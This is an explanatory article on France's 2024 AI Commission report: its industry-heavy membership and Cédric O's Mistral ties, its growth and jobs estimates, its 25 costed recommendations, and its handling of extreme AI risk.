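# France's 2024 AI Commission report (the Aghion–Bouverot report) and its influence on French AI policy

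## How the commission was formed and who sat on it (September 2023 to March 2024)

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission was a panel of fifteen experts that advised the French government on AI policy between September 2023 and March 2024. Its chairs were Philippe Aghion, an economist who studies innovation, and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, one of France's most selective universities. On 13 March 2024 they gave President Emmanuel Macron the commission's report, "IA : notre ambition pour la France" ("AI: our ambition for France"), with 25 recommendations and a request for about €5 billion a year in public money for five years. Many people call it the Aghion–Bouverot report.

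Much of the debate about the report has been about the commission's members. Several worked for, or owned part of, companies that stood to gain from public investment in AI and from light regulation. None specialised in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it.

### France and AI in 2023

France already had an AI strategy, based on a 2018 report by the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani. Aghion told parliamentarians on 26 March 2024 that the state had since committed about €3 billion over eight years (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made that strategy look dated. Bouverot told the same hearing that ChatGPT had reached a million users in five days, compared with two and a half months for Instagram and three and a half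 years for Netflix.

A chatbot of this kind runs on a foundation model, a large AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. EU law calls this a "general-purpose AI model". Training one takes a lot of computing power, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Some developers keep the trained parameters, or weights, private, while others release open models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Meta and the Paris start-up Mistral AI released open models in 2023, so rules on open models directly affected their business.

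The European Union was then finishing the AI Act, its regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's 2021 draft regulated uses of AI, with heavier duties for riskier ones. ChatGPT made this approach harder to apply, because one model could now serve thousands of uses that its developer had never planned. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of foundation models themselves. France opposed this, and in November 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in proposing that these developers follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first, instead of binding rules. The CSNP (2024), a French parliamentary commission on digital affairs, described a split between supporters of very protective regulation and supporters of a minimum that would not hinder research, and thought generative AI had sharpened it. The deal reached in December 2023 kept binding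 rules. The heaviest ones, such as testing for severe risks and reporting serious incidents, apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

Meanwhile, the British government was preparing a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, six weeks into the commission's work. The summit centred on extreme risks from the most advanced models, including existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. France signed the summit's declaration, which acknowledged that such models could do catastrophic harm. That same month, in another forum, the French government opposed binding duties on the models' developers. The two positions are compatible, since a government may want research and testing without legal obligations, but they left unclear how seriously France took the danger.

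### The mandate and the method

Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne launched the panel on 19 September 2023 as the "generative artificial intelligence committee". The press release, Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité* (2023), gave the members six months to make concrete proposals for adapting the national strategy. Borne's office wanted more training, more investment in French innovation and regulation suited to each sector. It linked sovereignty to mastery of the algorithms and raised questions of ethics, work and productivity. It did not mention catastrophic risk or AI safety. In the same release, Aghion said the panel would look at how to close the gap with American and Chinese investment.

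The government had asked for a plan to make France competitive before the commission began its work, so almost any panel that accepted the job would probably have written a report focused on competitiveness.

The members and fifteen supporting rapporteurs met on Fridays at the Collège de France, the Paris research institution where Aghion holds a chair. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), the official English version of the report, reports 23 plenary sessions and 600 hearings. That is roughly 25 hearings a week, far too many for the plenaries, so small groups must have held most of them. About 7,000 people also contributed through Agora, a government consultation app. Because they chose to take part, their replies are a useful list of concerns but a poor measure of French opinion.

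The members wrote that they had given the final text their "general approval" and that it represented a "majority consensus". The word "majority" suggests that some members objected, although a consensus normally means that nobody objects strongly. Readers cannot tell from the phrase who disagreed or about what.

### The fifteen members

Borne's office described the members as follows.

| Member | Post in September 2023, as announced |
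|---|---|
| Philippe Aghion (co-chair) | Economist of innovation |
| Anne Bouverot (co-chair) | Chair of the board, École normale supérieure |
| Gilles Babinet | President of the National Digital Council |
| Joëlle Barral | Scientific director, Google |
| Alexandra Bensamoun | Law professor, expert on the culture ministry's copyright council |
| Nozha Boujemaa | Digital trust officer at the retailer Decathlon, co-chair of an OECD expert group on AI |
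| Bernard Charlès | Chief executive, Dassault Systèmes (industrial software) |
| Luc Julia | Expert in generative AI |
| Yann LeCun | Vice-president and chief AI scientist, Meta |
| Arthur Mensch | Founder, Mistral AI |
| Cédric O | Consultant, former digital minister |
| Isabelle Ryl | Director of the Paris AI research institute PRAIRIE |
| Franca Salis-Madinier | National secretary, CFDT Cadres (trade union) |
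| Martin Tisné | Co-founder, Open Government Partnership |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Computer science researcher |

The announced posts slightly understate industry's presence. Barral worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Julia was chief scientific officer of the carmaker Renault, and O had co-founded Mistral five months earlier. Varoquaux, a member of the commission, later counted eight technology executives, four academics and three people from civil society in *AI impact, futures stakes, and governance* (2024), a talk for a conference in Shanghai. So the critics are right that industry had a majority, by one seat, and Varoquaux had no obvious reason to exaggerate the figure.

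The most detailed criticism comes from the counter-report, "IA : nos craintes pour la France" ("AI: our fears for France"). Volunteers from Pause IA, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, wrote it in about 400 hours, and fourteen experts reviewed it. Pause IA objects to the commission's industry majority, its lack of any AI safety specialist, and its inclusion of members whose employers profit from open models and weak rules. It also disputes what the commission wrote about extreme risks. Because Pause IA is an advocacy group, its factual claims need independent checking. The table supports its claim about AI safety. Boujemaa worked on trust in digital systems, and Varoquaux listed biosecurity and "critical emergent behavior" among the risks of AI in his Shanghai talk, but extreme risk was no member's main subject. LeCun was already one of the best-known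 public sceptics of existential risk.

Bouverot defended the selection from the first day, when she told Hôtel de Matignon that the panel's strength lay in its mix of French and international, technical, economic, social and regulatory experience. She has also argued that most AI innovation happens in companies. That is a fair point about large language models in 2023, since a panel without anyone who had trained one would have struggled to judge what computing power or data a French developer needed. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about who was missing, because the panel could have included a safety researcher and kept all its engineers.

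The commission's defence was that the government had appointed its members in a personal capacity, for their expertise, and that they reached their conclusions "independently of the executive and legislative powers". This addresses independence from the government and parliament, but the critics' complaint is about independence from industry, and members appointed in a personal capacity keep any shares they own.

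### Cédric O and Mistral

O's case drew the most attention. He had advised Macron and the prime minister on the digital economy from 2017, and he was the minister responsible for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consultancy, Nopeunteo, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. The deputy Philippe Latombe gave these dates at the start of a parliamentary hearing with O on 13 May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O*, 2026). O was therefore advising an AI company on public affairs for about five of the six months in which he helped write the commission's advice to the state on AI.

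The link to Mistral was public. A Prairie Institute biography mentions the company and the national AI committee in consecutive sentences. But the government's announcement omitted the link, and the report's page introducing the members gives only their names.

For three years after leaving office, former French ministers need clearance for private work from the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), which polices conflicts of interest in public life. The criminal code forbids them to work for, advise or invest in a company that they supervised, contracted with or helped to take official decisions about in the preceding three years. The penalty is up to three years in prison and a fine of €200,000.

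The counter-report says HATVP banned O from taking stakes in the digital sector, but the actual decision was narrower. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), which cleared his consultancy, barred him from companies about which he had taken official decisions as minister. For digital companies in general, it urged particular caution and suggested that he consult HATVP before investing in one or taking one as a client. Mistral was founded eleven months after O left government, so he could not have taken any decision about it as minister, and his investment does not appear to breach the ban.

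In a case with different facts, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022) stopped him from joining the board of the IT group Atos, because his office had given opinions on state grants to Atos for quantum computing, 5G networks and cloud services.

The June 2022 decision also barred O, in his private work, from approaching the economy, finance and digital ministries until 20 May 2025. He could not approach ministers who had served alongside him, or his former staff, until three years after they had stopped working together. Seven weeks after the commission started work, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) allowed him to join the board of the consultancy Artefact under similar limits. These limits concerned French officials, so they did not stop O from arguing Mistral's case to the European Parliament, but a private approach to the French economy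 ministry on Mistral's behalf would have been a breach. HATVP did not discuss Mistral in either decision, or address whether sitting on a government commission at the government's invitation counts as an approach.

Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly believed O had lobbied the French government. "We know that Cédric O and Mistral influenced the French government's position", she told ministers during question time, according to the trade news site PYMNTS. The accusation comes without a date, a meeting or a document to support it. The government also had its own reasons to favour Mistral. Electron Libre's *The BPI's Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI* reports that the state investment bank BPI put money into Mistral's first funding round in 2023 and again into the second, and would not disclose how much. The state wanted a French rival to OpenAI and had invested in one, so it might well have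 opposed rules on foundation models without any prompting from O.

HATVP confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). Three months later, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) approved his plan to run a new education company, again with limits on lobbying. HATVP stated that this opinion held only for the education project, so it did not clear him over Mistral. In February 2026, Latombe asked HATVP's president, Jean Maïa, about a former digital minister who had become a shareholder and lobbyist for a well-known French AI company. Latombe named nobody, but the description fits O. Maïa replied, in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jean Maïa* (2026), that the case raised the question of whether HATVP could enforce the conditions it sets, and pointed to a new inspection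 plan. Given Maïa's doubts about enforcement, the lack of a public sanction is weak evidence either way.

O answered under oath in May 2026, telling the Assemblée nationale that his positions had not changed "one iota" since his time in government and offering to send quotations to prove it. He objects that the AI Act's rules on large models regulate a technology regardless of how people use it. He would accept strong obligations for risky uses, or for companies with very many users. He regretted that the EU was postponing its rules for high-risk uses such as products for children, although those rules would burden his own company, which sells AI education tools to parents. He added that the rules on large models were no problem for a company as well funded as Mistral but hurt small newcomers.

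Some of this counts in his favour, since people who merely speak for their investments do not usually ask for stricter rules on their own product. Other parts are less reliable. He told the deputies that a company needs authorisation to train a model above a certain threshold, whereas the AI Act requires it to notify the European Commission. He also dated the provisions he dislikes to September 2023, although the European Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models that June. Consistency does not settle the matter, because a person can sincerely hold a view and also profit from it, which is why governments ask for interests to be public.

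### How far the membership explains the text

Parts of the report follow the companies' interests, though one would expect all of it to do so if they had dictated it. The commission asked for a €10 billion investment fund, a tax credit for companies that train models on computing power located in France, and legal certainty for developers of open models. Mistral could expect to benefit from all three.

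Other parts of the report were less favourable to the technology companies represented on the commission. The commission wanted a world AI organisation with binding standards and audits, transparency about training data, and a commitment from large investors in computing power to give 1% of it to developing countries. It also called for tougher competition policy against the dominant cloud companies, including Google, Barral's employer. Aghion told the Assemblée nationale that outsiders can evaluate open models, users can adapt them to their own language, and new companies can enter the market more cheaply. These arguments apply regardless of who sells the models. The commission, which also included a trade unionist, made dialogue between employers and workers a cornerstone of its plan.

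The members' later careers do not settle the question of influence either, though they show how small French AI circles are. Bouverot became Macron's envoy for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris and co-chairs the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, a state advisory council. Aghion shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on growth through innovation. LeCun has founded a start-up that, according to O, raised €1 billion within weeks.

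The list of members shows who had something to gain and which expertise was missing, but not who wrote which passage. Without a record of dissent, outsiders cannot tell which arguments were rejected. An AI safety researcher would probably have changed little in the chapters on investment or training. If the lack of one mattered, it most likely affected the commission's judgement on extreme risks, the one subject on which no member had the specialist knowledge to challenge the majority view.

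## What the report proposed and the economic case for it (March 2024)

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission began its economic argument with the previous wave of digital technology. Between 2001 and 2022, wealth per head grew by 29% in the United States and by 14% in France. It found that industries that produced digital technology, or used it heavily, accounted for almost all of the difference in growth from 1997 to 2006. At the end of 2023, ten of the world's 100 largest technology companies were European.

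AI seemed to be following the same pattern. In 2022 venture capitalists invested $2.8 billion in AI in France and $56.8 billion in the United States. The commission estimated that American investment was three or four times as high relative to the size of the economy. This estimate is somewhat high. The American economy was about nine times as large at market exchange rates, which makes the ratio a little over two, or nearer three after adjusting for price differences between the countries.

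The commission concluded that the main danger for France was falling behind. If it did, the country would depend on foreign suppliers, and its existing companies would lose customers to rivals that adopted AI sooner. The commission cited China under the Ming and Qing dynasties, which turned away from foreign trade and technology. China's income per head went from nearly equal to that of France and Britain to a tenth of theirs by 1900. The comparison is strained, because French companies can buy American AI today and the commission itself wrote that hardly any country could keep AI out. Its figures on slow adoption are more persuasive. In France, 30% of companies used cloud computing, compared with 45% in Germany and over 70% in the Nordic countries.

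### The growth estimate

The commission estimated AI's effect on growth by assuming that it would raise productivity growth in the ten years from 2024 about as much as electricity or digital technology had. Electricity had added about 1.3 percentage points a year in Europe in the 1920s, and digital technology about 0.8 points a year in the United States in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

An extra 0.8 points of growth a year, compounded over ten years, would make the economy 8.3% larger than it would otherwise have been (1.008<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.083). An extra 1.3 points a year would make it 13.8% larger. On a GDP near €3 trillion, these gains come to about €250 billion and €415 billion, which fits the commission's range of €250 to €420 billion in 2034. (One passage mentions €500 billion, which does not match.) The commission compared the gain to the whole output of French industry.

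The commission also wrote that AI could double France's growth rate, but this is true only at the top of its range of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The government expected medium-term growth of 1.35% a year. Adding 1.3 points almost doubles that, while adding 0.8 points raises it by about 60%. Aghion used a figure of about one point when he presented the report to the Assemblée nationale.

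The commission called this gain from automation temporary because, once every company has adopted AI, GDP stays higher but returns to its old growth rate. Growth would be permanently faster only if AI also kept helping people find new ideas more quickly. The commission's examples were AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and GNoME, which proposed 2.2 million possible new materials that laboratories still have to make and test. It compared AI to calculus and the microscope, which opened up whole fields of science, but declined to estimate the effect.

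The analogy with electricity is weak on timing. The large gains from electricity came only some twenty years after the technology was invented, when small electric motors let factory owners rearrange machines that had been laid out around a central drive shaft. The commission expected AI to spread faster because it is easy to install and suits service work. It cited a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of customer service agents, whose productivity rose by 14% in the first month with an AI assistant and by 25% over five months. Studies of consultants and managers found gains of 25 to 35% on typical tasks. These are large effects, but faster work on individual tasks does not raise a company's total output by the same percentage.

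More fundamentally, the estimate assumes that AI will matter about as much as electricity or computers, which is what it is supposed to show. The lower figure, €250 billion, is also based on America's experience of the digital boom. France largely missed that boom, so the figure is what France would gain if it matched the American gains this time, rather than a cautious minimum. Nor is it the return on the commission's plan, because much of the gain would come from companies using AI, wherever it was made, and some of them would do so without public money.

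The commission named one serious obstacle, weak competition. In its account, Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft first raised American productivity, then grew so dominant that they discouraged new companies, and growth slowed. With AI, it said, these companies are dominant from the start.

### Acemoglu's objection and the evidence since

In May 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu published a far lower estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would take over or assist by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimated that about 20% of tasks were exposed to AI and that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. An average saving of about 14% on these tasks would raise productivity by about 0.66% over the decade. That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, under a tenth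 of the commission's lower figure. Including the extra investment that AI would attract, he expected GDP to be roughly 1 to 1.5% higher after ten years.

Aghion and Simon Bunel, a former rapporteur for the commission, replied the following month in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* They kept Acemoglu's formula but used inputs from other published studies, which gave estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. They also argued that AI's falling cost would make more tasks worth automating, and that the formula omits AI's effect on the production of ideas.

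Aghion and Bunel's inputs are more convincing than Acemoglu's. His 23% figure came from research on computer vision, where each use can need its own costly system, whereas one language model can serve thousands of uses. Models have also become much more capable since 2024. Still, Aghion and Bunel's median estimate of 0.68 points a year is below the bottom of the commission's range, and would mean a gain of about €210 billion after ten years.

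Better models have not yet produced visibly faster growth in France, where GDP grew by about 1% a year in 2024 and 2025. Uneven adoption is part of the explanation. In its 2025–26 session, the Sénat reported that small and medium-sized companies were taking up AI quickly, but that 32% of small and very small companies resisted it. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots saved their users about 3% of working time, with no measurable effect on pay or hours. Two years of slow growth cannot refute a ten-year estimate, particularly one based on the effects of electricity, but they do count against the commission's suggestion that the gains might start to appear soon.

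### Jobs

The commission expected AI to be good for employment overall and ran its own study to check. Using a survey by Insee, the national statistics office, it compared 321 companies that first adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that had still not adopted it by 2020. Employment had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand. Afterwards it grew faster in the companies that adopted AI, mainly because they created new jobs, and the effect was similar for men and women. But companies that used AI for administration or marketing cut mid-level administrative and sales jobs.

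This evidence is limited because the companies chose to adopt AI, and some may have done so because they already expected to grow. They all adopted it before ChatGPT existed, so the study covers older systems and provides little evidence about generative AI. Adopters may also have taken customers from their rivals, which would move jobs between companies without adding any. The commission admitted this possibility but cited American research that found job growth across whole industries.

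The report's evidence on generative AI was thinner. Freelancers on an American online platform lost work and income after ChatGPT appeared. In Brynjolfsson's study, customer service agents with an AI assistant were less likely to quit, which the commission counted as a sign of a positive effect on employment. That is a poor inference, because a company can keep its staff longer without employing more people.

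For the economy as a whole, the commission relied on estimates of how much of each occupation's work AI could do. It used an International Labour Organization (ILO) estimate that AI could directly replace about 5% of jobs in a country like France and assist the workers in another 13%. It gave less prominence to an International Monetary Fund study in which 60% of jobs were highly exposed to AI and about half of those could be automated. That is roughly 30% of all jobs, six times the ILO figure.

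The difference shows how much the results depend on where researchers draw the line between replacing workers and helping them. The commission noted that such scores leave out jobs that do not exist yet, and that companies will not automate a task unless doing so is profitable, both of which suggest a smaller loss of jobs. But the scores also hold AI's abilities fixed at their 2023 level, which biases them toward understating the loss.

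Later evidence has been mixed. The Danish study found no effect on employment either, while Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. An economy can avoid mass unemployment, as the commission predicted, even if young people find it harder to get a first job in fields such as programming. The commission expected some professions to shrink, but its study of companies could not have detected this pattern.

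### The 25 recommendations and what they cost

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission costed each recommendation over five years.

| No. | Recommendation (shortened) | € million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public debate and awareness | 10 |
| 2 | Research on AI and jobs | 5 |
| 3 | Dialogue between employers and workers | 0 |
| 4 | Support for open models | 0 |
| 5 | Environmental transparency, low-impact AI | 100 |
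| 6 | AI in higher education and secondary schools | 1,200 |
| 7 | Continuing training for workers | 200 |
| 8 | Training for creative professions | 20 |
| 9 | Digital capacity and AI in public services | 5,500 |
| 10 | AI and data in health care | 3,000 |
| 11 | AI tools for teachers and schools | 1,000 |
| 12 | Investment in digital companies | 3,600 |
| 13 | European semiconductors for AI | 7,700 |
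| 14 | Computing power | 1,000 |
| 15 | Reform of personal data rules | 16 |
| 16 | Access to cultural heritage data | 35 |
| 17 | Transparency about training data | 0 |
| 18 | Attracting international talent | 10 |
| 19 | "AI exception" in public research | 1,025 |
| 20 | Use of AI across the economy | 2,600 |
| 21 | AI in culture and the media | 60 |
| 22 | Diplomacy for global governance | 300 |
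| 23 | National AI governance | 5 |
| 24 | Evaluation of AI systems | 15 |
| 25 | Monitoring of market concentration | 0 |
| | **Total** | **27,401** |

The cost table in the official English version repeats recommendation 18 in place of 19, which is really the "AI exception".

Technology and industry would get 45% of the money, and services for citizens 35%. Governance would get about 1%, nearly all of it for diplomacy. A small budget does not always mean a low priority, since a rule about training data or mergers costs the state little. But evaluating AI systems requires salaries and computing power, and the report proposed €15 million for it, about 0.06% of the total.

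People often call the report pro-innovation, which is fair. The commission wanted to remove some procedures, mainly in research and health data, but it also backed stricter rules for AI developers and dominant companies, and a say for workers.

### Investment, chips and computing power

The "France & AI" fund would have combined €7 billion from companies with €3 billion from the state to finance start-ups and help smaller companies adopt AI. If all 250 or so large French-controlled companies took part, each would pay in around €25 million. For the longer term, the commission wanted to steer household savings towards innovation, for example by changing the tax treatment of life insurance. It calculated that 0.1 to 0.3% of French savings would be enough.

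Semiconductors were the largest single item, at 28% of the budget. The American company Nvidia had 80% of the market for designing graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train AI, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made 85% of the most advanced chips. The commission did not propose to compete with them directly, because it thought public money alone would not be enough. It wanted Europe to specialise in chips for running trained models and for AI inside everyday devices, where the market was less settled. The target was sensible, but this was the riskiest spending in the plan, because a new chip industry takes many years to build and may never find customers.

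The report proposed only €1 billion for computing power, because the commission expected private companies to build most of the data centres. The state would organise a group purchase of chips, guarantee demand for new data centres, and help connect them to the electricity grid. The tax credit was meant more to draw data centres to France than to subsidise computing.

The commission set a target of 30,000 H100 GPUs, then Nvidia's leading model. It assumed 2,000 chips each for five companies that train foundation models, 200 each for fifty that adapt such models, and ten each for a thousand that only use them, which adds up to the target. It also assumed that training a next-generation model would take about 1,000 chips. Four months later, Meta released Llama 3.1, which it had trained on more than 16,000. The commission knew that demand was growing fast, and warned that its figures were short-term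 projections. It also noted that Meta planned to buy 300,000 such chips in 2024, ten times the target for the whole of France. In parliament, the deputy Alexandre Sabatou asked the commission's chairs whether €25 billion could be enough when OpenAI alone was worth more than €100 billion.

### Public services and personal data

The €5.5 billion for public services was meant mostly for shared technical foundations, including hosting, computing power and skilled staff. The commission warned against both a single giant AI project run from Paris and relying on ChatGPT for everything. It preferred tools that many departments could adapt, such as Albert, a state-built model that summarises administrative text. It also wanted officials to shape the tools, as a tax official had done by suggesting LlaMendement, which helps the finance ministry process budget amendments.

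The proposals on personal data cost very little but were among the most contentious. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may generally process personal data without prior authorisation, and regulators can punish breaches afterwards. France had kept an authorisation requirement for much health research, sometimes at three levels. The commission wanted to abolish these extra steps. It also wanted to shorten response times at the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), France's data-protection authority, give it more resources, add innovation to its mandate and bring people with experience of innovation onto its board.

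The GDPR would still apply in full if France abolished the procedures that EU law does not require, and faster access to data could help patients. But a fine after a leak does not make medical records private again, and the commission itself wrote that technology increasingly makes it possible to re-identify people from anonymised data. Senator Sonia de La Provôté told the chairs that their report seemed to treat patient protection as an obstacle. Asking the CNIL to promote innovation might also make it slower to punish the companies it is trying to help.

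### Research, training and competition

The commission proposed an "exception" for public AI researchers, which it summed up as "zero hindrance". Universities and institutes would commit to answering researchers' requests within a set time. Researchers could earn more than €80,000 a year without complicated arrangements and work part-time for companies, and the state would at least double its funding for AI research. The commission had heard that administration took up at least a third of a researcher's time, and that private salaries were commonly ten times higher. Research Professional News pointed out that AI scientists would be paid more than their peers. Researchers in other fields face the same paperwork, but the commission argued that general reform was too slow for a field moving this quickly, so it proposed the exception for AI as an experiment.

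The commission projected that by 2034 France would need about 56,000 people a year to develop AI and 25,000 to apply it in fields such as law or health. Specialised courses had fewer than 17,000 places in 2021, so the commission asked for at least three times as many. Its main proposal for workers whose jobs AI would change was continuing training, for which it proposed €200 million over five years for the whole country. The commission noted that the postal group La Poste alone had set aside €500 million over five years for digital training of its own staff. Companies would bear much of the cost of training, but €200 million still looks small beside the changes the commission expected.

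Competition policy had no budget because the EU holds most of the powers. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, covers only part of the AI industry, and the AI Commission asked for rules to fill the gap. It was concerned that cloud companies' investments in AI developers, such as Microsoft's in OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google in Anthropic, might give them control of the developers without a formal takeover. Regulators usually look at a company's present market share. The commission wanted them to ask what share it could have in future and which newcomers it might keep out.

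### Whether France could afford it

The plan would have cost about 0.3% of public spending. Aghion told the Assemblée nationale that total spending was due to rise by more than €200 billion over five years, so the government could pay for AI by letting other items grow more slowly. He distinguished running costs, which he thought the state should restrain, from investment that would produce growth and later help repay the debt. This works only if the investment pays off, and the growth estimate cannot show whether spending on chips or a public investment fund would. Political conditions were also unfavourable. Senator David Ros reminded the hearing that the government had just announced cuts to research and higher education, two areas where the commission wanted to spend more.

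## What the report said about extinction and other severe risks, and how it has held up

The commission put its views on extreme risk in the first part of the report, under the title "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". It answered the question "Should we be afraid of AI?" with "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant."

The commission wrote that today's AI would not bring about the end of humanity, and compared this fear with fears about earlier technologies, such as the mistaken belief that the speed of trains would blind passengers. But railways also caused serious accidents, and governments had to respond. The commission concluded that the response to AI should be proportionate and should not deprive France of the technology's benefits. Varoquaux repeated the comparison in Shanghai, where he wrote in his slides that past inventions had brought new dangers, "some fantasized".

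The commission wrote that no AI could yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, let alone threaten humanity. It said such prospects were hypothetical, might never materialise and "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". But it also said they called for vigilance, so France needed to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems.

The commission claimed that existing systems could not cause extinction, and that the possibility of later ones doing so should not be the basis of policy. It did not rule out that possibility. The first claim was true in March 2024, and hardly anyone disputed it, because people who worry about extinction worry about future systems. The argument therefore depends on the second claim, which has little support. Governments prepare for many things that may never happen, including pandemics. Whether to prepare depends on how likely the event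 is, how bad it would be and how long the preparations take, and the commission estimated none of these.

The comparison with trains has a similar weakness. Engineers made railways safer by learning from accidents, which works only if society survives the first big failure. Still, the commission had a reasonable point about priorities, since AI was already producing fraud and discrimination in 2024, and experts did not agree on which measures would make extinction less likely.

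### The misattributed statement

The commission began its discussion with a statement from the spring of 2023, whose signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear conflict. The commission attributed the statement to 60 experts and celebrities, but its footnote cites a different text, the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published on 22 March 2023. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement that May, and hundreds of people signed it.

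The letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, while the statement was a single sentence about priorities. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement but not the letter. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with commission member Yann LeCun, also signed the statement. A reader who followed the footnote would mistake the warning for part of a campaign to stop the industry.

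### What the critics got right and wrong

This error is one of the objections that the counter-report and CeSIA have raised between them. CeSIA, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, is a Paris organisation that teaches AI safety, does research and advises on policy. It runs courses at the École normale supérieure, whose board Bouverot chaired. According to the funding site Manifund, the association EffiSciences set it up in May 2024, two months after the report appeared.

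The critics also object that the commission judged the danger by the models of its day and ignored research on AI safety. Both objections are valid. In its chapters on fear of AI and on machines smarter than humans, the commission cited the misplaced letter, two opinion polls, a study of biological attacks and a paper that sorts AI systems by level of ability. It cited no work on how an AI system might come to pursue goals its developers did not intend, which is the main subject of AI safety research.

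Contrary to other criticisms, the report covers bias and some future progress. The commission's chart of risks includes discrimination and the reproduction of stereotypes, and the commission warned that biased training data would remain a problem. It also told readers to prepare for machines that surpass humans "in many, many areas". It expected AI to reason, do mathematics and understand the physical world, and thought that by 2030 people would have AI support in every task, at work and at home. It expected robots to take longer, and mentioned self-driving cars, whose arrival companies kept postponing, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines often struggle with what people find easiest.

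A better criticism is that the commission expected machines to overtake people but did not ask whether people could still control them. It described a bad future in which information bubbles weaken democracy, workers feel out of place beside competent machines and a few companies capture most of the value. These problems are serious, but humans remain in charge of the technology in each of them. The commission seems to have relied on its forecast that machines would surpass people gradually, giving institutions time to adapt.

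The commission's evidence on public opinion was also awkward for its argument. It reported that 68% of French people wanted a pause in AI development, and interpreted this as a mix of fascination and fear. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* describes a later OpinionWay poll in which 42% wanted to slow AI down sharply or pause it for a time, and 8% wanted to speed it up. The questions differed, so the lower figure does not show that people have become less worried. CeSIA commissioned the poll and has a stake in the answer, but neither result suggests much public demand for a race to develop AI.

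### Three classes of risk

The commission sorted risks into three classes. Risks of imperfection are failures of the system, such as leaks of private information, biased answers and invented facts. One American lawyer had relied on court cases that ChatGPT made up. Risks of malicious use involve people using AI to commit cybercrime, spread disinformation, watch whole populations or build weapons. Systemic risks affect society as a whole, through lost jobs, concentrated power or electricity use. The commission also listed "critical emergent behavior" in its chart but did not explain the term.

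The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts chaired by Bengio, classifies risks in a similar way, as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Its second edition came out in February 2026 (PR Newswire, 2026). One job the French commission wanted to give its world AI organisation was to review the state of knowledge, as the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, does. The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent so far.

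The international experts classify a possible loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. This is more useful than a vague entry on a chart because it treats the problem as a fault developers can look for before releasing a model.

### Why the commission opposed a single safety office

The commission proposed that French regulators share technical staff and testing tools, rather than have one authority, which it compared to an "AI Safety Office", enforce the whole AI Act. It argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, so every regulator has to learn to deal with it. The people who check medical devices, for example, know best what can go wrong with an X-ray machine that contains AI. If a single office took over, the other regulators would have less reason to build their own skills.

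Two months earlier, *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), a paper from the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, had called for a single authority to evaluate risks from the most advanced models. Sector regulators are a good choice for AI in hospitals or banks, but none of them is responsible for testing whether a foundation model can help someone make a virus. The AI Act gives much of that work to the European Commission's AI Office, which weakens the case for a French equivalent. France still needs its own specialists, and by February 2025 it had grouped several public bodies into an evaluation institute, INESIA, according to LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory.

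### The hearing in parliament

Nobody mentioned extinction when the co-chairs appeared before deputies and senators on 26 March 2024. Senator Stéphane Piednoir, who chaired the hearing, wanted less science fiction and more action, and gave mass unemployment as his example of a fantasy about AI. The parliamentary office that held the hearing later published a report by Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, who thought science fiction had led to excessive hopes and to fears that were "not always justified".

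Bouverot described the commission's attitude as "reasoned optimism". She told the Assemblée nationale that society had noticed some of the risks of social networks too late and should not repeat the mistake with AI. When Senator Sylvie Vermeillet asked about deepfakes, Bouverot suggested watermarks, penalties for fraudulent use and lessons from nursery school onwards. She also pointed to a new institute on AI and society, independent of the large technology companies.

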